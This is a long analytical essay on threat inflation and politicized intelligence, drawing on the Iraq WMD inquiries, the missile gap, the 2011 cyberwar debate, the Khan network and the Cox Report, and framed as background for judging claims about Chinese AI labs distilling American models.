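| 100 | 0.95 (inflated) | 19 | 5 | Act |
| 400 | 0.15 (honest) | 12 | 5 | Act |
| 400 | 0.02 (understated) | 1.6 | 5 | Do not act |

If the harm is the smaller one, reporting a probability of 0.15 as near-certainty reverses the decision. If it is the larger one, acting is already right at 0.15, so anyone who believes the loss would be that large has no need to exaggerate the probability.

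The other numbers can be inflated too. If the measure prevented only 5% of the 100-unit harm, it would only break even if the threat were certain. The claim that a ban will work therefore needs evidence as much as the claim that the danger is real. Once a speaker calls a threat existential, $L$ becomes so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any measure. The rule is also crude because it compares a measure only with doing nothing. A less burdensome measure, or waiting a few months for better evidence, might do more good.

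The probability often depends on a chain of premises. For example, a warning about distillation might depend on five: that a foreign laboratory trained on an American model's answers, that it gained an ability it would otherwise have lacked, that the ability is dangerous, that the finished model lacks safeguards and that someone will use it to do harm. If each premise is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each premise would have to be about 96% likely for that probability to reach 80%.

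Real premises are seldom independent. If they tend to be true together, their joint probability can be as high as 80%, and if they tend to exclude each other, it can be far below 33%. Sceptics can also abuse the method by splitting a claim into more and more steps until it looks absurd, or by ignoring other routes to the same harm.

### Failing to warn

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, in which officials understate a danger. In this example, that mistake causes the larger loss. Acting on the inflated figure wastes 2 units, because the measure costs 5 and prevents an expected 3 units of harm. Failing to act because of the understated figure loses 7, because the measure would have prevented an expected 12 units of harm at a cost of 5.

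False alarms can make this failure more likely. In the spring of 1973 Israel spent heavily preparing for an Arab attack that never came. That autumn Israeli military intelligence rated the chance of war as low almost until Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. The spring alarm was not the only reason for the mistake, but it had given more credibility to the people who doubted the warnings. In the United States, the White House adviser Richard Clarke warned two administrations about al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. If officials had been punished only for exaggerating threats, they would have had one more reason to ignore him.

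### Why debate did not correct the claims about Iraq

In a democracy, opposition parties, reporters and experts are supposed to expose false claims before they lead to war. Scholars call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann asked why it failed in 2002 and 2003, when the information needed to refute nearly all of the administration's claims about Iraq already existed inside and outside the government.

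Part of his answer was the White House's control of secret information. Only the White House has access to all national intelligence, and it can choose what to release. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war, the administration published part of an intelligence estimate and kept forty caveats and dissents secret. It released the dissents only the following July, four months after the invasion.

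The president's authority also gave the administration an advantage it would not have had on a domestic issue, where Congress, the courts and other institutions have comparable standing. For years the debate had been about whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought it could. The president's authority helped the administration shift the debate to whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans directly. Kaufmann compared this shift to the 1850s, when slavery replaced economic policy as the main issue in American politics and split the Democrats, who had long held a majority. The new question split the Democrats again in 2002. Authority also helped the administration against outside experts. In a December 2002 poll, Americans trusted the administration over the international weapons inspectors by 52% to 36%.

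The institutions that should have resisted threat inflation were weak. Many Democrats feared looking soft, and reporters may have feared losing their official sources. In a study of two weeks of network television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 sources in stories on Iraq were US officials, and only 4% were Americans expressing scepticism. Independent experts disagreed among themselves, and pro-war think tanks could answer any critic with an expert of apparently equal standing. A year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

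Kaufmann also pointed to the shock of September 11, but he considered the other causes lasting features of American politics. He acknowledged that a single case can't show how often such failures happen. In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), the political scientist Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation. Kaufmann was quick to clear the intelligence agencies of error, but later inquiries blamed them heavily.

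His account only partly fits the dispute over distillation. Companies and agencies hold the traffic records, as the White House held the intelligence on Iraq. But outside researchers can download and test many of the Chinese models, whereas they could not search Iraq themselves.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians soon warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. An internal review from 1968, which the CIA (1970) later placed in its historical files, shows how the official estimates changed:

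- December 1957: the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961.
- February 1960: it would probably have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961.
- September 1961: it had 10 to 25 launchers, a figure that also proved somewhat high.

Analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about how many missiles the factories were making or where the army was putting them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, wrote in a draft note in February 1961 that his office would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out. The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for missile sites did not mean that there were none. This was sensible in such a large and secretive country, but it meant that only a search of nearly all the likely areas could prove them wrong. Khrushchev, the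 Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting of mass production.

Self-interest made the error worse. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a retrospective by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, compares the forecasts each service made in 1960 of the number of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961. The Air Force, which stood to gain money for its own missiles and bombers, expected about 200. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, expected about 50, and the CIA's figure lay in between. But all the forecasts were too high, so budget rivalry explains why they differed better than it explains the shared error.

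Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel who spied for the West largely settled the question in 1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) reprints the revised estimate and a dissent by the head of Air Force intelligence, who still believed that there had been about 50 launchers that summer. One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He was inferring weapons from hostility, which is half of the circular argument that Kaufmann later found in the case for war with Iraq.

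By Kaufmann's tests, most of the official estimates look like honest error. The analysts recorded dissents on both sides and corrected their estimates drastically once they had better evidence. That evidence also strongly supported their figures for Soviet medium-range missiles, so they had not erred in the same direction on everything. The Air Force's estimates come closer to inflation, as do the speeches of politicians such as John F. Kennedy, who presented an uncertain forecast as fact when he said that the country was facing a gap and "gambling with our survival". In partial defence of such politicians, Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only with a satellite mission in late 1961, a year after Kennedy's election.

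British analysts came close to being the disinterested observers the definition describes. They used much the same raw intelligence as American analysts, had no stake in American budgets, and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. But they did relatively badly on shorter-range missiles, so having no stake in a dispute does not guarantee a good estimate.

The ICBM gap turned out to be in America's favour, perhaps from as early as 1959. By then the alarm had helped to start or speed up about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird.

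### The cybersecurity debate of 2011

Half a century later, the charge of inflation itself needed testing. Brito and Watkins (2011) argued in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* that Washington was exaggerating the danger of cyberattacks much as it had exaggerated the threat from Iraq. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favours markets over regulation, and the warnings they criticised came with proposals to regulate private networks.

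Brito and Watkins's main complaint was that officials offered evidence of one threat as proof of another. A commission of politicians, executives and former officials had reported that hackers probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared this to trying doorknobs and said it was not evidence that anyone could shut down the power grid.

Brito and Watkins were equally critical of *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Clarke, the former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. The book described an attack that could kill several thousand Americans and cause a national blackout within fifteen minutes, but its verifiable evidence was mostly of traffic floods that had knocked websites offline for a few hours. Clarke and Knake blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which three investigations had traced to soot and dust on the insulators.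 They also wrote that countries such as China had planted "logic bombs", hidden programs that can later cause damage, in American infrastructure. Brito and Watkins called this speculation because the sources were anonymous.

They did not deny that cyber threats were real, and they said what would count as good evidence. Their example was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and whose code anyone could examine. They wanted officials to declassify more, and to show that a regulation would do more good than harm before adopting it.

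Specialists disagreed about the paper. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "good" in *The Cyberwar Arms Race* (2011). *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, conceded that contractors were chasing money and that Clarke's book contained errors. But contractors can profit from a real problem, and secrecy may hide good evidence as well as bad. The reply added that anything that can fail by accident, such as a power grid, can also fail because someone attacks it. It compared the demand for numbers to asking for an accurate count of foreign spies before paying for the CIA. The comparison goes too far, since a government can act on a rough estimate and still admit that it is rough.

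Later events partly supported both sides. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, which showed that an attack on a power grid was possible. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. In February 2024 US agencies reported that a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, in some cases at least five years earlier, to prepare for possible sabotage. That resembles what Clarke and Knake had described. But no known cyberattack has come close to their fifteen-minute catastrophe, and intrusions from around 2019 don't show that their claims were true in 2010. Brito and Watkins were largely right about the public evidence in 2011, but a reader who took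 their paper as a reason not to protect the power grid would have made a serious mistake.

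## Politicized intelligence and what the Iraq inquiries found

Declassifying more evidence, as Brito and Watkins wanted officials to do, doesn't always expose weak claims. Before the Iraq war, the American and British governments published summaries of their intelligence that expressed more certainty than the secret assessments behind them. Inquiries in both countries later reconstructed how the doubts had been left out. Much of the argument since then has been about politicized intelligence, whose content or presentation someone has distorted to serve a policy or a political interest.

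### How intelligence becomes politicized

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences" in an interview with his university, SMU (*Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*). Policymakers may pressure analysts, or analysts may slant their findings to suit their own views. Rovner thinks either leads to false confidence, because people who want to win an argument do not want an estimate that hedges.

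One form of politicization is a demand to change a conclusion. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, gives the example of General William Westmoreland, who in 1967 reduced the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objections of CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The size of the Tet Offensive a few months later showed that the reduced estimates were too low. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under Presidents Biden and Trump, considers this form the easiest to recognize and perhaps the rarest.

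Pressure can also work without an order. A policymaker may keep asking the same question, or give more access to analysts whose answers are welcome. Analysts who give way can believe they were simply persuaded, so this kind of influence is hard to prove. It also looks much like proper scrutiny. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) urged policymakers to press analysts, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", about what they did not know. Richard Betts, another scholar of intelligence, has observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they merely disagree.

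Officials can also leave the analysis unchanged and use only the parts that support their case. Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, argued in 2006 that the Bush administration had done this to justify a war it had already decided on.

Shared assumptions can produce the same errors even if nobody wants a particular answer. Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the main judgements about Iraq were plausible given Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but probably would not have reversed them.

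Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* traces many cases of politicized intelligence to public advocacy. A leader oversells a threat to win support for a policy, and then needs the intelligence to match. Once the agencies have publicly endorsed the leader's case, they also have a reputation to defend, and a correction would embarrass both them and the leader.

### What the inquiries examined

The Senate Intelligence Committee conducted the first major American inquiry. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and collected over 30,000 pages of documents. They concentrated on the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement of Iraq's weapons. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the estimate's key judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence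 reporting". The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, and the senators postponed the question of how the administration had used the intelligence.

Five days later Lord Butler, a former head of Britain's civil service, published the review of British intelligence that Tony Blair had appointed him to lead. He found that much of the intelligence was unreliable and that some came from untested agents, according to RFE/RL (2004). He also criticised the government's September 2002 dossier because readers might think it rested on "fuller and firmer intelligence" than it did.

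The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President Bush and led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, reported in March 2005. It found that the American intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, bad analysis and a failure to explain how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The president had not authorised it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

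The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) answered that question four years late. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, the report found that officials' claims about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons largely matched the intelligence, although the intelligence was wrong. Their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not match it, and neither did their confidence that Iraq would be easy to pacify. The report thus cleared officials of inventing most of the weapons claims but didn't excuse them for leaving out disagreements over the intelligence.

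Sir John Chilcot's inquiry had the widest remit, covering British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 (Chilcot, 2016, *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*). It found that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also found that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces Britain's agreed assessments, had not made clear to Blair how much remained unproved, according to extracts in Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government*. Butler had already criticised the presentation of the intelligence, but Chilcot went further by comparing Blair's own words with the JIC's assessments.

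### The earlier underestimate

American analysts had once made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered a large one that had brought Iraq much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

The intelligence agencies overcorrected only years later. In 1997 a committee of nuclear specialists estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make bomb material, but could not say whether that period had begun. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards a new programme. But by 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991, and the attacks of 11 September had made a missed warning seem even less forgivable.

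According to the WMD Commission, the suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons was reasonable at first but gradually became a presumption. Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have them. When Iraq gave an innocent explanation for a purchase, they called it a "cover story". Iraq had used cover stories before, but analysts who treat every denial as evidence of guilt cannot discover that they are wrong.

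### The aluminium tubes

The best example of this reasoning comes from a dispute about dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and weapons uses. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were meant for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb.

Specialists at the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, doubted from April 2001 that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. By 9 May they had found that Iraq used similar tubes to build 81-millimetre rockets and had held 66,737 of them in 1996. They accepted that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge, but judged the walls too thick and the diameter too small for a sensible design.

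On 2 July the CIA wrote that the tubes' dimensions "match" those of a centrifuge from the 1950s, but the tubes were more than twice as long and their walls more than three times as thick. Over the next year the CIA produced at least nine more assessments with no new support for its view. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not see or challenge them. The CIA sometimes mentioned that others disagreed, but its director, George Tenet, testified that he had not known of the debate until mid-September 2002. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that until then he could only have given the president the CIA's side.

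On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The agencies had not yet met to settle the dispute. On 16 September the CIA gave outside contractors its own data, and a day later they endorsed its conclusion without consulting any other agency about the data.

The estimate of 1 October included long dissents from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, but its main text credited "most agencies" with the view that the tubes were part of compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Two of those agencies collected signals and images and did not analyse intelligence from all sources. The four agencies that did were evenly split over the tubes. The majority view that Iraq was reviving its programme also obscured a disagreement about the evidence. The Energy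 Department reached that conclusion on grounds other than the tubes, while the CIA would not have reached it without them.

Three days later the government published an unclassified white paper that described the dissenters only as "some" who believed the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. The public could not tell that they included the government's own nuclear specialists. Intelligence officials told the senators that publishing such a disagreement might give Iraq a plausible cover story. This was a weak reason to hide the rocket explanation, because Iraq had already told international inspectors in 1996 about rockets made from the same kind of tube.

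Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the dispute when he addressed the UN Security Council in February 2003, but Congress had already authorised the war. Investigators in Iraq later concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

Trusting the specialists would not have been enough. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons were judging a question in their own field when they supported the CIA, because they thought the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. They were wrong, and the WMD Commission found that they had not looked for basic information. The Energy Department had better evidence, including an Iraqi rocket that used such tubes.

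### Curveball

Most of the biological weapons case came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom American agencies called Curveball. From early 2000 the Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated reports of his interviews, in which he claimed to have worked on mobile factories for biological agents. The Americans could not question him themselves until March 2004.

In December 2000 the agencies made their caveats clear, writing that they could not confirm any production of biological agents and that the reporting came from "a single source". In the October 2002 estimate they stated that Iraq had biological weapons and judged that all key parts of its biological weapons programme were active. The Senate committee found that previous assessments had stated only that Iraq could have such weapons. Readers of the 2002 estimate had to look beyond its main judgements to learn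 how little evidence supported them.

The white paper dropped even the words "we judge", which presented an opinion as a fact. Pillar, the officer responsible, told the Senate committee that he had asked for the change as a matter of style, because he did not know which body would sign the paper and "we" might refer to nobody. But a similar white paper from 1998 had largely avoided "we" and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 paper also added that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". In the secret estimate, the agencies had said that Iraq would attempt such attacks if Saddam feared for his regime's survival, or possibly for revenge.

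The last chance to restore the caveat came before Powell's speech. A division of the CIA's operations directorate had spent months pointing out Curveball's flaws, and Powell was personally trying to remove weak material, but he never heard about the doubts. Some officials knew of the problems but not how much depended on Curveball. Others knew how much depended on him but not of the problems, and a few knew both and did not tell Powell. Powell told the Security Council that he had "firsthand descriptions" of biological weapons factories on wheels. The speech also included information from a second source, whom the Defense Department had declared a fabricator almost a year earlier. The agencies had no consistent system for recalling that source's reports.

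After the invasion, analysts who visited Iraq learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995 and that he had been abroad during an accident he claimed to have seen. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

### Forty-five minutes

The British claim began with a report that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) issued at the end of August 2002. Its source was passing on what an Iraqi officer had told him. The JIC used the report in an assessment on 9 September, writing that chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes.

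The intelligence report referred only to battlefield weapons, which could not reach Britain, as the Acronym Institute explained in its analysis of Butler's findings. The JIC had not stated this limit clearly, and the dossier of 24 September left it out. The dossier's foreword, which carried Blair's name, warned that Iraq could have some of its weapons of mass destruction ready within 45 minutes of an order. The next day *The Sun* ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom" above a story about British troops and tourists in Cyprus.

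Before the dossier was published, Brian Jones, who led the chemical and biological weapons specialists in defence intelligence, objected in writing that parts of it were too certain. His superiors replied that another report, too secret for him to read, answered his doubts about whether Iraq was producing such weapons. SIS withdrew that report in 2003 and later admitted that the 45-minute report had also "come into question".

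Butler concluded that the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what it referred to. He also recorded a suspicion that it had been included because it was eye-catching. The claim's origin was doubtful, and readers who knew it was a second-hand report about battlefield shells would have been much less alarmed.

Blair's foreword also changed the wider assessment, describing Iraq as a "current and serious threat to the UK national interest", while the JIC had judged that Saddam's ambitions were limited to his region and to threats at home. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* reported both findings and Chilcot's view that the foreword reflected what Blair believed.

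### Did pressure change the analysis?

None of the inquiries found that a politician had ordered analysts to change their judgement of Iraq's weapons. They differed over what else counted as pressure, and some were not allowed to investigate everywhere it might have occurred.

| Inquiry | Leaders' use of intelligence | Pressure on analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | Postponed | No evidence that it changed weapons judgements, but three Democrats objected |
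| Butler, 2004 | Examined the dossier | No deliberate distortion, but strain on the JIC's neutrality |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | Outside its mandate | No evidence, but a climate that discouraged dissent |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2008 | Compared speeches with intelligence | Not its subject |
| Chilcot, 2016 | Examined over eight years of policy | No improper influence on the dossier's text |

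The Senate committee's 2004 finding covered Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA, which the analysts involved did not describe as pressure. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, complained that the report did not explain what it was like to assess Iraq after the most senior officials had "forcefully and repeatedly stated their conclusions publicly". The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that there was no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst. These positions don't really contradict each other, because Roberts was describing the analysts' testimony and Rockefeller was describing the conditions they had worked in.

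The order of events supports Rockefeller. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* noted that Cheney had said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate existed. The CIA had started the public white paper in May 2002, after a White House meeting. The agencies began the secret estimate only in September, when senators asked for it, and finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. The WMD Commission accepted the analysts' view that the hurry had not altered the main conclusions.

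The commission's own evidence is harder to reconcile with its statement that there was "no 'politicization'". Some analysts told it that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. An Energy Department official denied any political pressure but said the department had not wanted to announce before the war that Iraq was not reviving its nuclear programme. After the invasion, managers forced out two analysts who had pressed the CIA to correct its assessments. Carnegie Endowment (2005) considered this the most damning part of the report, and Slate's *The Big Idea* argued that the commission's account of the tubes was proof of politicization.

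Both critics had a point, but the removals came after the war began, so they cannot have changed the estimate. The removals show how the CIA treated people who exposed its mistakes. In an internal survey, 17% of analysts in the weapons centre said managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23% across the CIA's whole analytical directorate, so the problem was not confined to Iraq.

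The analysts' testimony is stronger evidence against open coercion than against influence. An analyst who has absorbed what superiors expect will sincerely say that their judgement was independent. Lord Hutton, who investigated the death of a British weapons expert in 2003, rejected the charge that the government had knowingly put false intelligence in the dossier, but thought that Blair's wish for a strong case might have "subconsciously influenced" the JIC to strengthen the wording.

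Still, pressure isn't needed to explain why analysts believed that Iraq had weapons. Other Western services believed it too, although they had shared so much intelligence that their agreement was poor confirmation. Pressure explains the analysts' certainty better than it explains their belief. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the shift in the October 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. This still seems the fairest reading of the American evidence.

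### Directive 203 and its limits

In December 2004 Congress passed a law that made a new director of national intelligence responsible for the objectivity of analysis. The law also required alternative analysis and an ombudsman to hear analysts' complaints of bias or political interference. The director's office turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021) lists the directive's five standards: analysis should be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with good tradecraft.

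The tradecraft standards address the failures over Iraq most directly. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate reported facts from assumptions, consider other explanations and say whether a judgement has changed. Words of probability have fixed ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. Under these rules, an analyst who wrote that Iraq had biological weapons would have had to explain how much that judgement depended on one man whom the American agencies had not been able to question directly.

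Zulauf, who was the ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, reports that official surveys show politicization is rare. These surveys are better at finding open disputes than pressure analysts have stopped noticing. Several serious disputes have also arisen since the reforms. In 2015, some 50 analysts complained that senior officers at US Central Command had altered assessments of the Islamic State, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon's inspector general did not substantiate the most serious charges, but found that many analysts believed their superiors had distorted the intelligence.

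The intelligence community's analytic ombudsman faced his hardest test before 2025 in 2020, when analysts from several agencies complained about the handling of intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in the US election. The ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, concluded that officials in the office of the director of national intelligence had misrepresented analysts' work. He also found that some analysts on China held back because they disliked the administration's policies. He went to tell the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe had broken the law, and carried a signed resignation letter in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe sent the report to Congress unchanged, but not until January 2021, two months after the election.

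Since 2025 the main dispute has been over the dismissal of intelligence officials. According to Curlee, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. A finding that it had would have supported the use of a wartime deportation law, but the council concluded that it had not. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the conclusion, and Gabbard dismissed the chair when he refused. Curlee also says the administration fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over assessments of damage in Iran that contradicted the president.

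The administration replies that it is restoring objectivity and ending its opponents' misuse of intelligence. As CIA director, Ratcliffe ordered a review of the 2016 assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win. Curlee accepts that the review found real faults, including a rushed timetable and the use of an unreliable dossier over senior analysts' objections. But a bipartisan Senate inquiry had upheld the assessment, and Curlee thinks the public denunciations and criminal investigation that followed the review went far beyond correcting mistakes.

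Curlee is a critic of the administration and was close to these events, having passed on the request about Venezuela. A president may also have many good reasons to replace senior officials. In the Venezuelan case, however, Curlee describes a request to reconsider, a refusal and then a dismissal, which is close to the textbook definition of direct pressure.

Directive 203 offers little protection here, because it binds analysts but not the leaders who can overrule or remove them. Leaders can even invoke it. When the CIA withdrew 19 finished assessments, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, Ratcliffe said they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Curlee wants Congress to require a written reason for every withdrawal and to protect the ombudsman from dismissal. The rules would still not cover speeches, where politicians left out several of the caveats about Iraq.

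### Eight questions for a public threat claim

The record suggests eight questions for anyone who reads a public warning, including the accusations against Chinese AI laboratories that a later section examines.

1. Who first supplied the information, and has anyone independent questioned that person or examined the original data?
2. How many separate sources remain after reports that repeat one another are counted only once?
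3. Which parts did someone observe, and which did someone infer from capability, past behaviour or motive?
4. Which specialists disagree, what evidence do they have, and does the public version identify them?
5. What innocent explanation would fit the same facts, and who has tested it?
6. What finding would lead the speaker to withdraw the claim?
7. Did the wording become firmer or broader between the internal assessment and the public statement, and did new evidence justify the change?
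8. Had the speaker already committed to a policy, and can the people who did the analysis correct it without risking their jobs?

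## Earlier alarms about copied technology

Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the inquiries could only study how a false claim persisted. AI capabilities do spread, and in that respect they are more like three other cases: the centrifuges Pakistan copied from the Netherlands, the American warhead secrets China obtained, and the encryption software the United States tried to keep out of other countries. For each case one can ask whether the threat was real, whether copying mattered more than independent invention, whether governments could control the item, and what drawbacks control had.

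### The Khan network

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at its Almelo plant translating documents on its newest centrifuges. India had just tested a nuclear device, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

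Khan and his suppliers then sold what he had copied. Iran began buying centrifuge designs and parts in 1987, North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya began placing orders in 1997 and also obtained drawings for a bomb. In October 2003 American and British officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, more than 28 years after he left the Netherlands.

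The delay arose mainly because officials gave a true warning lower priority than other goals, not because they lacked evidence. Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work in 1975 because of suspicions about him. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance, so it continued its aid through the 1980s despite what it knew about the enrichment plant.

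Copying clearly saved Pakistan time, but it is less clear whether Pakistan would have failed without it. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many states could develop a basic centrifuge on their own. Yet buying designs and thousands of parts was not enough for Libya, which had still not enriched any uranium when it gave up. It had few people who could make the machines work, while Pakistan had Khan and a large engineering staff.

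Governments had a fair chance of controlling the spread of centrifuges, because the machines needed special steels, bearings and electronics that few companies could make. European firms legally sold Pakistan many of these goods in the 1970s, when export lists covered complete centrifuges better than their parts. Stricter lists would have cost those firms some sales, but the bigger drawback of acting would have been a diplomatic quarrel with an ally.

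### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. Four months later its staff learned of suspected espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*, and a declassified version of nearly 900 pages appeared on 25 May 1999.

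The House Select Committee reported in its chapter on warheads, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on intercontinental missiles. It judged that the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources" and were "almost certainly" continuing. The main evidence was a document with design information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. A Chinese "walk-in", an informant who approached the CIA uninvited, had handed it over in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, although its analysts still thought the information was genuine. The committee admitted that it was hard to tell how much the thefts had sped up China's work "because so much is unknown".

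The intelligence agencies had published their own findings five weeks earlier, in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). Robert Walpole, who led the work, had told his team to separate what they knew, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they were guessing. The agencies agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its programme. But China had also learned from conferences, publications, leaks to the press, declassified documents and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each source had contributed. They saw no sign that China had modernized its deployed nuclear forces as a result.

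Both groups believed that espionage had occurred and had helped, but they differed over how much anyone could know. The more cautious findings received less attention. That June, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) observed that the assessment had been "lost in the political firestorm".

John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, had voted for the report but listed its exaggerations the day it came out. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he noted that the intelligence agencies were sure of the loss of design information on only two warheads, the W-88 and the older W-70. China had learned classified facts about four others, such as their ratio of weight to explosive yield. The report's overview nevertheless claimed that China now had design information "on a par with our own". Spratt replied that the United States had conducted 1,045 nuclear tests and China fewer than 50. The overview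 also listed a guidance component as stolen, although it had been on sale for years and flew on Boeing 747s.

These mistakes mostly made the threat look larger, which is one of Kaufmann's signs of inflation. The committee made some of them in haste. It had learned of the warhead losses late, relied on a few witnesses and never called the senior weapons designers. It was more careful about satellites, which it had investigated for longer. It rejected a rumour that China had recovered American encryption equipment from a crashed rocket, and found that Chinese rockets might have become more reliable but had gained no range, payload or accuracy. Spratt also accepted the committee's basic finding that China was spying on laboratories with poor security.

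In December 1999 four specialists published a longer critique at Stanford University, edited by Michael May, a former weapons laboratory director. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) asked what China had taken that was not already public, whether it could use that information to build new warheads without testing, and how such warheads would affect American security. They found nothing in the committee's report that traced a Chinese warhead to an American source. They also thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, which China had stopped in 1996. The walk-in's document might prove that China had secret information, but it did not show where the leak had occurred.

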